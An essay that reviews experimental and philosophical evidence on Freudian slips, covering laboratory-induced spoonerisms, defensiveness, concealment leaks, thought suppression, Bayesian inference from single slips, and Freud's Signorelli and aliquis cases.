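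In Freud's account, a suppressed thought causes the slip. Here an ordinary exchange of sounds produces the embarrassing phrase, and the speaker then suppresses it before saying it aloud. If this also happens outside the laboratory, embarrassing slips should be rarer in conversation than chance exchanges of sounds would make them. That would slightly weaken Meringer's argument that most slips are harmless, because speakers would already have stopped some of the embarrassing ones. It would not give any reason to think that the taboo slips people do hear are more meaningful.

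The 1979 experiment suggests that people don't stop all improper slips equally strictly. Men in the neutral group made sexual and electrical slips equally often, although they might have been expected to stop more of the sexual ones. Perhaps phrases like "fast passion" were too mild to stop, or the sexual phrases were easier to produce by accident.

A person who makes many taboo slips may have more taboo thoughts, form more taboo phrases by accident, or be worse at stopping them. The patients with Tourette syndrome illustrate the last possibility, since we don't need to assume they have stronger hidden wishes than other people to explain why they might blurt out an obscene word.

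## Do anxious or defensive people make more revealing slips?

If a topic causes slips only because it is on a speaker's mind, people who have it equally in mind should make related slips about equally often. Freud's theory adds an inner conflict, which is stronger in some people than in others. It therefore predicts that if two men read the same word pairs in front of the same attractive assistant, the one with the stronger conflict will slip more.

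Even if anxious or defensive people did make more revealing slips, that would not prove Freud right. A man who is anxious about sex may think about it more in a woman's company, which in Dell's model is enough to cause more slips. Experimenters also can't assign personalities at random, so anxious people may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with hidden wishes. Poscheschnik and Crepaldi (2022) write in *Only Chance and Circumstances?* that there has been little systematic debate about Freud's account of slips in 120 years.

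### Personality and the monitor

In their 1979 study of personality, Baars and colleagues derived a prediction about the monitor from Freud's idea. If slips express private states, and those states depend on both personality and the situation, then the monitor should check both whether a phrase is proper language and what it means to the speaker at that moment. They reported that their test supported the prediction.

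A monitor like this could make slips more or less frequent. A man who is anxious about sex might be quicker to stop "fast passion" because the phrase alarms him, or he might let it through because it suits what he is already thinking. Only the second result would support Freud's view. Baars's 1985 review of what makes related slips more frequent listed situations and moods but no personality trait. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the earlier result, though it doesn't mean the result was wrong.

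### Defensive students in Brussels

The Brussels experiment by Thieffry and colleagues provides more detailed evidence. In it, 55 students made 37 slips. Each student saw 32 target pairs that could produce a taboo slip and 32 that could produce a neutral one. The neutral pair "mauve phare" (purple lighthouse) could become "fauve mare". A 2023 talk abstract from INTERPSY, the psychology laboratory in Nancy where some of the researchers work, gives the taboo example "mite bol", which could become "bite molle" ("limp dick").

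The students made 21 taboo slips and 16 neutral ones, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.348). But they said nothing on 30 taboo trials and 7 neutral ones (p = 0.005), as if they sometimes gave up when they were about to say something obscene.

The researchers measured defensiveness with the Marlowe-Crowne scale, 33 statements that people mark true or false. One is "There have been occasions when I took advantage of someone". Nearly everyone has done this, so someone who denies many such things is presumably protecting a favourable self-image. Psychologists designed the scale in 1960 to measure the wish to look good to others, and many have since used it to measure defensiveness.

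Defensiveness in this sense is different from anxiety. When Thieffry and colleagues gave the scale to a separate group of 958 people, those with higher scores tended to report less anxiety (a correlation of −0.32). The researchers did not measure anxiety in the students who did the slip task.

They divided the students at the median score of 18. The averages in the paper correspond to these totals:

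| Response | Less defensive (25 people) | More defensive (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo slips | 5 | 16 |
| Neutral slips | 6 | 10 |
| Other speech errors | 58 | 102 |
| No answer | 27 | 10 |

The more defensive students averaged 0.87 slips each, compared with 0.44 for the others. Most of the gap comes from taboo slips, which the defensive students made 2.7 times as often (p = 0.033). The difference in neutral slips was not significant (p = 0.36), but the abstract from INTERPSY states that defensive participants made more slips of both kinds.

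### Two measures of "defence"

Thieffry and colleagues also studied how defensiveness might lead to slips, using Freud's distinction between two ways of thinking. The *primary process* jumps between things that are superficially alike and releases tension at once. The *secondary process* is more organised and holds those associations back. The researchers count both as defences because, like Freud, they think the mind exists to ward off excitation.

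GeoCat, a six-item test, measured primary-process thinking. In each item, the students saw a figure made of simple shapes and chose which of two others was more similar to it. One had the same parts in a new arrangement, and the other had new parts in the same arrangement. Choosing the figure with the same parts counted as primary-process thinking, and the students did so an average of 1.5 times out of six.

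For the secondary process, the researchers used a list of 20 words. Each word came with a second word that reversed its sounds and a third that was unrelated, and the students chose which was more similar to the first. "Note", for example, came with "tonne" and "barbe" (beard). Most students chose the reversed word nearly every time, but a few often chose the unrelated one, which the researchers interpret as a defensive avoidance of ambiguous language. In an earlier experiment that flashed the words too briefly for people to see consciously, scores on the Marlowe-Crowne scale had predicted this avoidance.

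Together, the two measures accounted for 25.7% of the variation in how many slips the students made, although the paper's abstract reports 30%. Students made about 0.19 more slips for each extra time they chose the figure with the same parts, and about 0.10 more for each extra unrelated word. The measures predicted neither the other speech errors nor the silences. Thieffry and colleagues conclude that slips, unlike other errors, are intentional mental acts.

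The lack of any link with other errors is the best part of this evidence, because it counts against carelessness as the explanation. A careless student might say that "note" resembles "beard" and also stumble over word pairs, but that student should have made more of the other errors too.

Some people may be worse at noticing rearranged sounds, which is a more ordinary explanation than defence and is distinct from carelessness. "Tonne" contains the same sounds as "note" in a different order, and "fauve mare" contains nearly the same sounds as "mauve phare", also reordered. Someone who is poor at noticing this may be less likely to choose "tonne" and less likely to catch a spoonerism before saying it. This would affect spoonerisms more than other errors, even if the person weren't defensive. The researchers could check by giving people a plain test of how well they recognise and reorder speech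 sounds.

This explanation doesn't extend to GeoCat, where people who treated rearranged parts as similar made more slips. But GeoCat forces a choice between the two processes, and psychoanalytic theory counts both as defences. If people who preferred the same arrangement had made more slips, the researchers could have attributed that to secondary-process defence. They did predict the direction they found, which counts in their favour, but the opposite result would have been only weak evidence against the theory.

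A more direct difficulty is that the two measures did not predict taboo slips. If hidden sexual wishes cause slips, we would look for their effect first in the sexual phrases. In the more defensive half, the two measures accounted for about a third of the variation in neutral slips but had no significant relation to taboo ones (p = 0.24). In the less defensive half, GeoCat predicted neutral slips but was almost unrelated to taboo slips (p = 0.857).

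The researchers also claim that only highly defensive people slip because of inhibition, since the word list predicted slips only in that half. But the paper doesn't report a test of whether the two halves differed, and a result can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly. The claim about the less defensive half is also weakly supported. The model with both measures was not significant, and GeoCat alone was significant only in a one-sided test.

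### How much can 37 slips show?

The finding that defensive people make more taboo slips is largely based on three French phrases, which account for 17 of the 21 taboo slips. One of them, "belle pipe" ("nice blowjob"), accounts for nine. All three allude to the penis, but Thieffry and colleagues point out that four other possible slips on the same theme never occurred. They suggest that "belle pipe" was easy to say by mistake because *b* and *p* are similar.

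The result also depends on very few people. The paper's test of who slipped at least once implies that 16 of the 30 more defensive students slipped, compared with 6 of the other 25 (p = 0.027). If one fewer of the more defensive students and one more of the others had slipped, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.10.

The researchers tested the doubling in the number of slips with one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. They report p = 0.025 from one test and 0.048 from another. Two-sided tests give 0.050 and about 0.10. A one-sided test makes sense if a difference in the other direction would be of no interest, but here it would have been very interesting, because people who care about looking good might well speak more carefully and slip less.

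The split at the median is another weak point. It groups a student just above the cutoff with the highest scorer rather than with a student just below it. The scale was also unreliable in this sample. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items on a questionnaire correlate with one another, was only 0.49, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. If 0.49 is the scale's actual reliability and scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the students were in the wrong half.

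Thieffry and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the small sample. In their group of 958, alpha was 0.75, and scores correlated well (0.60) with another questionnaire about repressive defensiveness. That is good evidence for the scale in general, but a small sample makes alpha uncertain rather than low. They also argue that the split must be valid because it predicted slips, but this assumes the result they need to establish. Their argument is stronger if they only mean that random error in a scale usually hides a real difference instead of creating one.

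The order of the tasks allows another explanation. The students completed the Marlowe-Crowne scale and the word list after the slip task. Someone who had just said "belle pipe" with an experimenter sitting behind them might have been especially keen to appear respectable. The slip would then have raised the defensiveness score, rather than defensiveness causing the slip. This would fit the stronger result for taboo slips. Giving people the scale a week before the slip task would rule it out.

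People who want to make a good impression may also follow instructions more faithfully. The more defensive students may therefore have tried harder to memorise the word pairs, which would have primed them more strongly. If so, they should also have remembered more pairs afterwards, and the researchers could check this from what the students wrote.

### Are there two censors?

Thieffry and colleagues use Freud's two kinds of censorship to explain why the defence measures weren't linked to taboo slips. In their view, the later check applies society's rules and acts against "bite molle" whoever is speaking, while what repression blocks depends on the person. In their example, someone who once had a nasty experience in a lighthouse may find "mauve phare" very taboo. Slips that look neutral could then come from private conflicts, which would explain why the defence measures predict them.

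*Laboratory induced slips*, a poster by Thieffry, Fernandes and colleagues for a February 2025 meeting of American psychoanalysts, puts this more strongly. It attributes neutral slips to repression and taboo slips to suppression, which is conscious or nearly conscious holding back. The poster reports the same 37 slips as the paper, so it adds an interpretation but no new evidence. It also gives 25.7% as the share of variation explained in neutral slips, whereas the paper gives that figure for all slips together.

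Nobody asked the students what neutral subjects such as lighthouses meant to them, so the private conflicts behind the neutral slips are hypothetical. The theory could also have explained the opposite result. If the defence measures had predicted taboo slips and not neutral ones, one could easily have said that repressed sexual wishes were breaking through.

The social censor also fits the results poorly. If it enforces social rules, people who care most about approval should make fewer taboo slips, but they made more. Thieffry and colleagues reply that forbidden themes are under greater pressure in defensive people, so these themes escape more often. Taboo slips would then depend on inner conflict, yet the researchers introduced the social censor to explain why such slips seemed not to depend on it.

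The silences make this even harder. Thieffry and colleagues suggest that many of them were taboo slips that students stopped themselves from saying. Only 7 of the 37 silences came on neutral trials, so at least 20 of the 27 in the less defensive half came on taboo trials. If we count these as slips and add the five taboo slips that this half said aloud, we get at least 25 among 25 people. The more defensive half had at most 26 among 30. On this count, the less defensive students formed taboo slips at least as often but stopped more of them. But the averages suggest that one or two people produced most of the 27 silences, so this conclusion isn't secure either.

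The laboratory could still test the idea of two censors. INTERPSY's *Newsletter #38* (2026) describes a course that teaches psychology students in Nancy to induce slips and use GeoCat. Researchers could randomly assign some people to do the task in front of an audience and others to do it alone, believing that only a computer would process the recording. If one censor enforces social rules, taboo slips should be more common in private, while neutral slips should be about as common in both settings and remain linked to the defence measures.

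Testing for repression would require a different list for each person. Researchers could learn about a distressing event in someone's life, such as a car accident, and build some target pairs around it. They would give the same pairs to another participant for whom the words had no special meaning. If people made more slips on their own pairs, that would support the activation claim, since an upsetting event is likely to be on a person's mind. To support the psychoanalytic account, the increase would also have to be larger in people who score high on the defence measures. Even then, researchers would have to show these people were unaware of the connection.

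## Does trying to hide something make it slip out?

The 1979 experiment didn't test the concealment claim, because nobody asked the men to hide anything. In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006) showed speakers a simple shape that their listeners couldn't see, and varied whether the speakers had to keep it secret.

### How "small" gives a secret away

A speaker and a listener looked at a display of shapes. Each time, the speaker hid one shape from the listener, then described another so that the listener could pick it out. According to *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, both people earned points if the listener chose correctly, and the listener could earn more by guessing the hidden shape. Half the time, the experimenters told the speaker to keep its identity secret.

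Suppose the speaker has to describe a triangle and has hidden a larger one. The listener can see only one triangle, so "the triangle" is enough to identify it. "The small triangle" is also accurate, but the listener may wonder what it is small compared with and guess that the hidden shape is a larger triangle.

People sometimes add "small" for no reason. The experimenters therefore included control trials in which the hidden object differed from the target in shape instead of size. A size word on these trials can't come from comparing a small triangle with a large one.

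*Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* reports that speakers used more of these adjectives when told to conceal the hidden shape, which suggests that they couldn't control what they gave away.

The rates were low, however. Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts (2011), in *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody*, report that speakers in the 2006 experiment used a size adjective on about 10% of test trials and 0.9% of control trials. If the 10% is an average over equal numbers of trials with and without the instruction, speakers who were trying to keep the secret gave it away on between 10% and 20% of trials. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* seems to overstate this when it describes speakers as "very likely" to give the hidden shape away.

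This experiment is much closer to a test of the concealment claim than the shock experiment was, because speakers saw the same kinds of display whether or not they had to hide anything. But the speaker probably meant to say "the small triangle" and didn't notice what it revealed, so it isn't a slip of the tongue in the usual sense. It is more like the men's choice of "jugs" for the hillbilly's moonshine than like "bad shock". The experiment shows that hiding something can affect which words people choose, but to explain slips this way we have to assume that the same influence also affects errors.

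### Colours, emphasis and money

Kaland and colleagues repeated the experiment with 42 Dutch-speaking students as speakers and added colours, so a speaker might have to describe a red cross while hiding a grey one. They also added a setting in which the listener could see both shapes. The table shows how often speakers mentioned the feature that distinguished the two shapes.

| Adjective | Listener sees both shapes | One shape hidden, no instruction | One shape hidden, told to conceal it |
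|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 65% | 36% | 52% |
| Colour | 78% | 56% | 69% |

Speakers were again more likely to give the hidden shape away when told to conceal it, by 16 percentage points for size and 13 for colour, both statistically significant increases. The rates were far higher than in 2006, perhaps because every display in the Dutch experiment contained a contrast in size or colour and speakers got into the habit of mentioning it.

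Part of the increase may have nothing to do with the secret, because people who are told to be careful may describe everything more fully. We can check this with adjectives that gave nothing away, such as size words when the two shapes were the same size. The instruction increased these too, by an average of 7.5 points for size words and 5 for colour words, but these increases weren't significant. Subtracting them leaves an increase of about 8.5 points each for size and colour. Kaland and colleagues analysed the adjectives that gave the secret away separately from those that didn't, so they didn't test whether the remaining increase could be due to chance.

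They also measured how speakers pronounced the revealing adjectives. Speakers who had been told to conceal a shape said "small" or "green" at a higher pitch, relative to the noun, than speakers whose listeners could see both shapes. Thirteen people who rated the recordings also heard these adjectives as more prominent. The speakers seemed to stress the word they should have left out. But the researchers didn't measure pronunciation when a shape was hidden and speakers hadn't been told to conceal it, so the emphasis may come from knowing something the listener doesn't, whether or not the speaker is trying to hide it.

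Perhaps the speakers didn't care enough about keeping a triangle secret. Wardlow Lane addressed this in her dissertation, *Not saying what's on your mind*, by making the task one of buying and selling. Sellers leaked information about the hidden object more often when they had both an instruction and a financial incentive to conceal it. Liersch and Wardlow Lane (2012) report the same pattern in *Can you keep a secret?*, which shares its main title with Holtzman and West's paper on language models. The dissertation and the article probably describe the same data, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations.

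The result makes it unlikely that the sellers didn't care. But they may not have realised that "small" was a clue, in which case the money couldn't have helped them and may only have made them pay more attention to the object they were hiding.

Attention alone does seem to matter. In other experiments in the dissertation, speakers were more likely to refer to a hidden object when it was salient to them, even though this could cause misunderstandings. *Taking common ground into account*, a brain-imaging study of similar descriptions, found that speakers without such pressures generally allowed for what the listener knew, though not on every trial. Wardlow Lane concluded that the best way to avoid mentioning something is to avoid thinking about it.

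### Why not thinking about something is hard

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that trying not to think about something can bring it to mind. He called this ironic process theory and published it in full in 1994. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) explains the theory.

Suppose a woman on a diet decides not to think about cake. She looks for something else to think about, such as a holiday, and tries to keep her mind on it. This takes effort. Meanwhile, an automatic process checks whether thoughts of cake are coming back. She isn't aware of this process, and it takes hardly any effort. (It is separate from the monitor that checks planned speech, although both look for failures.)

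To notice thoughts of cake, the automatic check has to be especially sensitive to them, which keeps cake easy to bring to mind. This does little harm as long as she can fill her mind with the holiday. But if she is rushed, in pain or trying to remember a telephone number, she has less attention for finding other thoughts, while the check continues as before. According to Wegner, she may then think about cake more than if she had been trying to think about it.

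Speakers with a hidden triangle could be in a similar position. To avoid mentioning its size, they have to know what to avoid, and choosing words for a listener already takes some attention. Kaland and colleagues say that Wardlow Lane and colleagues placed the effect at the stage when a speaker turns a message into words and arranges them grammatically. If so, the speaker includes the size comparison while building the phrase and fails to remove it.

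### White bears

Wegner and his colleagues had already shown in 1987 that a suppressed thought can come back later. They asked one group of people not to think about a white bear, and then to think about it. Another group did the same tasks in the opposite order. When asked to think about the bear, the group that had begun by suppressing the thought had it more often than the other group did. This is called the rebound effect.

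The Association for Psychological Science's *Cover Story* gives Wegner's explanation for the rebound. People who are trying to forget something look around for distractions, such as a ceiling fan, a candle or a remote control. Each becomes associated with the unwanted thought, so the room later reminds them of it.

Wang and colleagues point out that the difference could also partly reflect something like fatigue. The people who first suppressed thoughts of the bear had to think about it in the second half of the experiment, while the others did so in the first half.

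The rebound happens after people stop suppressing a thought, but someone keeping a secret is more concerned with what happens during suppression. Wegner and Erber tested this in 1992 by giving some people an extra mental load. In one experiment the load was time pressure on a word-association task, and in another it was memorising a string of numbers. People suppressing a thought were less preoccupied with it than people concentrating on it when there was no load, but more preoccupied with it when there was.

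The SLIP procedure creates both kinds of load through its short time limit and, often, its memory cover story. If a man in the 1979 experiment was trying not to think about the assistant, Wegner would expect him to fail under these conditions.

### Do the experiments agree?

Wang and colleagues combined 31 studies, published between 1987 and 2015, that compared people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it. They reported the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A positive number means that the suppressors had the thought more often, or that it came to mind more easily.

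| When researchers measured the thought | Mental load during suppression | Number of results | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression | no | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression | yes | 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| Afterwards | no | 38 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Afterwards | yes | 3 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 |

Suppression without a load worked well. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1.38 means that the average suppressor had the thought less often than about 92% of the people concentrating on it. With a load, the average suppressor had the thought more often than about 63% of the people concentrating on it. This fits Wegner's prediction, and the effect under load showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results.

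The result under load still comes from only seven comparisons with 355 people in total. Most of the studies with a load used one throughout, so Wang and colleagues were comparing different studies rather than the same task with and without a load. They also noticed that the studies that found the effect mostly used indirect measures, such as reaction times, while the one that didn't asked people to report their own thoughts. The kind of measurement could explain some of the difference. An indirect measure may be better for predicting slips, though, because a word can be ready for use without the person consciously thinking of it.

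The comparison group is a bigger problem for the concealment claim. People told to avoid a thought unsurprisingly have it less often than people told to concentrate on it. To test whether hiding a thought makes it more active, we would compare people suppressing it with people free to think about anything. Wang and colleagues excluded studies that offered only the second comparison because they were testing Wegner's theory, which concerns people doing the opposite of what they intend.

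This also makes the result under load harder to interpret. A load makes it harder to concentrate on a thought as well as to suppress one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect comes partly from suppressors having the thought more and partly from concentrators having it less. If the concentrators' drop accounts for most of the 0.34, suppression may have done little to strengthen the thought.

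The evidence for the rebound is weaker than its fame suggests. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001), found a small to moderate rebound that depended on the kind of thought and how researchers measured it. In 2020, Wang and colleagues estimated a small overall effect of 0.19, which was no longer distinguishable from zero after a correction for publication bias. That correction can be unreliable when results vary as much as these did, so they didn't conclude that the effect is absent and instead called for large experiments across several laboratories, with the analyses fixed in advance.

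Purdon (2020) writes in *Thought Suppression* that people accept the ironic increase as psychological fact even though the results are "highly inconsistent" and depend heavily on artefacts of the experiments. *Backfired?*, another review, still calls Wegner's theory the most widely accepted explanation. It reports that depressed mood, blood sugar and heart rate variability can also affect what happens during suppression, which may partly explain why laboratories get different results.

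### Hiding something without suppressing it

A person can keep a secret without suppressing the thought of it. A card player hiding a good hand can think about it freely as long as he doesn't show it. The speakers in the triangle experiments had to avoid revealing the hidden shape, but nobody told them not to think about it. Wegner's theory applies to them only if they tried to keep the shape out of their minds.

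People can also suppress thoughts that aren't secret. The men expecting an electric shock weren't hiding their worry, but they may well have tried not to think about it. Ironic processes could then have contributed to the slip "bad shock". If the men in both groups were suppressing something, we can't tell from the 1979 results how many of the slips came from the topic itself and how many from trying to avoid it.

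A simpler explanation for the increase in revealing adjectives is that an instruction to conceal the large triangle draws attention to it. In a model like Dell's, extra attention to the size difference would make "small" more active. Speakers without the instruction also knew about the hidden triangle, but they could ignore it and may have had it less in mind.

Experimenters could make the test stricter by telling a third group to remember the hidden shape for a quiz after each description, with no need to keep it secret. If these speakers said "small" as often as those told to conceal the shape, attention would be enough to explain the leaks. If those concealing it still said "small" more often, trying to hide the shape would itself contribute to the leaks. Adding a mental load would also test Wegner's explanation, since the load should increase leaks more among people trying to suppress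 the thought.

For now, the triangle experiments are the best support for a modest version of the concealment claim, that trying to hide something makes people somewhat more likely to give it away, possibly just because it keeps the secret in mind. A speaker with a 10% chance of leaking a secret in each description would have a 65% chance of leaking it at least once in ten descriptions if each were independent, and someone keeping a secret for years has far more than ten chances to give it away.

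None of this supports the repression claim. Wegner's automatic check looks for a thought the person has deliberately chosen to avoid, although the check itself is unconscious and so may sound Freudian. The speakers knew which triangle they were hiding, and the people in the white bear experiments knew they were trying not to think about a white bear.

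## What can be inferred from a single slip?

Experiments on slips compare groups of people. At best, they show that people with a topic on their minds make related slips more often than others do. Freud wanted to explain why a particular person made a particular slip, and we may be able to infer very little about that from a difference between groups.

Suppose a colleague means to say "I'll sign the letter" but says "I'll resign the letter". To judge whether he wants to leave his job, we need to know how often people make this slip when they are thinking about leaving, and how often they make it when they aren't. Nobody has measured either rate, so the numbers here are invented. Assume that 10% of speakers are thinking about leaving, and that they say "resign" 2 out of every 1,000 times they mean "sign", while everyone else does so 1 out of every 1,000 times.

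| | Speakers | Slips if each means to say "sign" once |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupied with leaving | 1,000 | 2 |
| Not preoccupied | 9,000 | 9 |

Of the 11 people who slip, 2 are preoccupied with leaving. Hearing the slip therefore raises the probability that the colleague is preoccupied from 10% to about 18%.

The general rule is:

odds after the slip = odds before the slip × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the slip if the colleague is preoccupied, divided by the chance if he isn't. Here it is 0.002 / 0.001 = 2, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9. Only the ratio matters. The slip is rare whether or not he is preoccupied, so its rarity doesn't make it more revealing, though it seems to. The ratio would have to be 9 to make it as likely as not that he is preoccupied, and 81 to make it 90% likely.

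A ratio of 2 isn't obviously unfair to Freud. In the experiment by Thieffry and colleagues, the more defensive students were about 2.2 times as likely as the others to slip at least once, and the evidence for even that difference was weak.

Listeners often start with a suspicion stronger than 10%. If we know the colleague had a job interview yesterday, we might already think it 80% likely that he wants to leave, and the same slip would raise this to 89%. We would probably be right, but most of our confidence would come from the interview.

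Even then, the slip may have had nothing to do with his plans. In the table, one of the 1,000 preoccupied speakers would have slipped anyway, at the ordinary rate, so the preoccupation caused only one of the 11 slips, or 9%. The slip is a leak only if the colleague is also keeping his plans secret. If half of the preoccupied people have told everyone they are leaving, and hiding it makes no difference to how often they slip, the chance of a leak falls to about 4.5%.

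### The slips people remember

The calculation assumes that we pick an occasion in advance and listen to what the colleague says. In practice, people remember the time he said "resign" and forget the hundreds of times he said "sign".

Suppose he has had 1,000 chances to make the slip, with the same things on his mind throughout. A preoccupied person would make it twice on average, and anyone else once. If we know he made it exactly once, that is slight evidence that he isn't preoccupied, and the probability that he is drops from 10% to just under 8%.

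A listener who wasn't counting knows only that the speaker slipped at least once. A preoccupied person has an 86% chance of doing so and anyone else has a 63% chance, so the probability that the speaker is preoccupied rises from 10% to 13%. After 3,000 chances to slip, nearly everyone will have slipped at least once, so the probability is barely above the original 10%.

Listeners can also treat a wide range of slips as evidence. Someone who suspects that the colleague is unhappy might have found a slip about escape, boredom or the boss just as convincing. If counting such slips adds 3 per 1,000 occasions to both groups, the rates become 5 and 4, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, and the probability is 12%.

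All this assumes that he said "resign" by accident. Baars points out in *When the Same Action Is Not the Same Act* that if a speaker deliberately repeats his own slip, an observer sees and hears much the same action. The words alone can't distinguish an accident from a joke, but the speaker's surprise or apology can help.

### Signorelli

Freud looked for hidden thoughts by free association, in which a person reports whatever comes to mind without criticising it. He began *Psychopathology of Everyday Life* with two long examples of memory lapses, which he explained in much the same way as slips of the tongue.

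The first lapse was Freud's own. While travelling by carriage through Herzegovina with a stranger, he wanted to mention the painter of the Last Judgment frescoes at Orvieto. He couldn't remember the name Signorelli and thought instead of Botticelli and Boltraffio, which he knew were wrong.

Freud and the stranger had just been discussing the Turks of Bosnia and Herzegovina. Freud had repeated a colleague's story about their resignation in the face of death, in which a patient's family addresses the doctor as *Herr* ("sir"). He had then held back another story, about the Turks' despair when they lose sexual pleasure, which he thought too delicate for a stranger. The subject of death and sex was connected with news he had received a few weeks earlier in the village of Trafoi that a patient of his had killed himself over an incurable sexual disorder.

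Freud linked these thoughts to the names as follows.

| Part of a name | Freud's link |
|---|---|
| Signor- in "Signorelli" | *signor* is Italian for *Herr*, which also resembles the start of "Herzegovina" |
| -elli in "Botticelli" | kept from "Signorelli" |
| Bo- in "Botticelli" and "Boltraffio" | Bosnia |
| -traffio in "Boltraffio" | Trafoi |

Freud did have some independent evidence, since he remembered changing the subject a moment before the name escaped him. But he was certain that he had not consciously thought of the news from Trafoi on that trip. He inferred that it must have been active from the resemblance between "Trafoi" and "Boltraffio". The active thought was supposed to explain that resemblance, so the resemblance can't also be the evidence that the thought was active.

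Freud remarked that a forgotten name and a suppressed thought need only the slightest association, and that one is nearly always available. He meant this to support his theory, but it makes such links much weaker evidence, because we can nearly always find one even when the suppressed thought played no part in the forgetting.

### The missing "someone"

In the other example, Freud was talking to a young man, Jewish like himself, who complained that his generation could not develop its talents. The man tried to end his complaint by quoting a line from Virgil in which Dido, abandoned by Aeneas, calls for a descendant to avenge her: "Exoriare aliquis nostris ex ossibus ultor". He left out *aliquis* ("someone"), changed the order of two other words, and challenged Freud to explain the omission.

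Freud asked for his associations. The man divided the word into *a* and *liquis*, and thought of relics, liquefying and fluid. He then thought of Simon of Trent, a child whose death people had blamed on the Jews, followed by St Augustine and an old gentleman called Benedict. Next came St Januarius, whose blood is said to liquefy in a church in Naples on a certain day each year. Then he hesitated. He had thought of a woman who might send him unwelcome news. Freud guessed that she had missed her period, and he was right.

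The guess is impressive, and this case is better than Signorelli in one respect, because the man really was worried that a woman was pregnant. But that doesn't show that the worry made him forget *aliquis*. Someone with that worry may arrive at it from almost any word if he keeps associating for long enough. Freud also prompted him by remarking that Januarius and Augustine both had to do with the calendar and by asking to hear more about the blood.

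The man wondered whether it might all be coincidence. Freud replied that every similar case he analysed would lead to coincidences just as remarkable. If so, finding such a coincidence tells us little about what caused the slip. A method that finds a hidden thought whether or not one caused the error has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Freud didn't test his method on errors whose causes he already knew, so he couldn't show that it fails when no hidden thought is responsible.

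### A copying error?

In *The Freudian Slip*, the Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro argued that an ordinary tendency, which he called banalization, could explain the omission. People who copy a text or quote it from memory often replace unusual forms with familiar ones. For example, they write the modern *antichi* for Ariosto's *antiqui*, even though the old spelling suits the rhyme better.

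Virgil's line is easy to get wrong in this way. *Exoriare* ("arise") addresses someone directly, while *aliquis* leaves that person indefinite. The combination is odd in Latin and almost impossible to translate literally into German, the young man's language. The well-known German translator Johann Heinrich Voss left out *aliquis*. The young man's version is easier to translate into German, which also explains why he changed the word order. Freud had attributed that change to an attempt to hide the gap.

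Timpanaro recognised that educated people often quote strange constructions perfectly. The line's difficulty alone therefore can't show why this man misquoted it on this occasion, and to that extent Timpanaro's explanation is also a plausible story about a single error. Its advantage is that copyists make such errors all the time, whatever their private worries.

Timpanaro had more trouble with Freud's Signorelli example. He regarded "Botticelli" as a banalization, the replacement of a name with a more familiar one, but Freud had said that "Signorelli" was just as familiar to him. "Boltraffio" was less familiar than either, so Timpanaro explained it as a failed attempt to correct "Botticelli". His account is almost as flexible as Freud's, since it can explain both familiar and obscure substitutes.

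A more damaging argument of his, as Rose summarises it in *Comment on The Freudian Slip*, is that one can also construct paths between the worry and all the words the man remembered. This is easy to believe, since *ossibus* means "bones", which lead to relics at least as readily as *aliquis* does, and *exoriare*, "arise", could suggest a birth. Freud supplied an example in a footnote. The young man told him later that *exoriare* had kept coming to mind with special clarity, probably because it was the first word of the line. Freud asked for an association, got "exorcism", and connected it with the saints. He thought this detail unimportant, but he took the clarity of the word as a possible sign of repression too. So both the word the man forgot and the one he remembered best could count as evidence for the same hidden thought.

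Several readers of the *New Left Review*, which had published two chapters of Timpanaro's book, defended Freud. Mitchell and Rey argued that grammar describes the conditions for a lapse but not the force that causes it. Beckett and Howe wrote that Freud wanted to know what the lapse revealed, not why it affected *aliquis*, and that Timpanaro had helped Freud by showing that *aliquis* was the word in the line most prone to a lapse. In *Freudian Slips and Slips of the Freudians*, Timpanaro replied that the tendency towards familiar speech is itself a process, and in most cases a sufficient cause.

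Beckett and Howe concede a lot with their argument. If grammar explains why the man lost *aliquis*, then his associations with relics, fluids and saints no longer help to show that the worry caused the omission. The worry may still have disturbed him enough that he misquoted the line, and he dropped the word that was easiest to lose. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs evidence that worried people misquote the line more often.

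Rose offered a better defence, which needs no wordplay. She pointed out that Freud's explanation also concerns the meaning of the whole quotation, which asks for descendants just when the man was hoping not to have one. But he left out only the word "someone", so the line he spoke still asks for an avenger to arise from his people's bones, despite his supposed objection to having descendants.

Researchers could have tested the two explanations by asking a few hundred German speakers who had learned the line at school to recite it. If a third of them had dropped *aliquis*, the worry would hardly be needed to explain the slip.

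### Does a link show a cause?

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected to free association in general. In *The Role of the Case Study Method in the Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, he argued that analysts may influence what their patients say, but that the method would fail even if they didn't. Associations can show that two ideas are connected in a person's mind, but not that one of them caused an error.

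Grünbaum (1999), in *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis*, set out what would show that a supposed cause is relevant to an effect. We have to divide people into those with the supposed cause and those without it, then find that the effect occurs at different rates in the two groups. The likelihood ratio uses the same two rates.

In a 1994 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum applied this to *aliquis*. He wrote that Freud's general claim that unpleasant motives cause such errors can be tested statistically, even if a single case can't. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose article had started the exchange, replied that we explain individual actions all the time without statistics, by seeing how they make sense from the person's point of view. In countless simple cases, he argued, we can check these explanations by predicting or influencing what people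 do. Nagel thought Freud had extended this method to behaviour that had seemed senseless.

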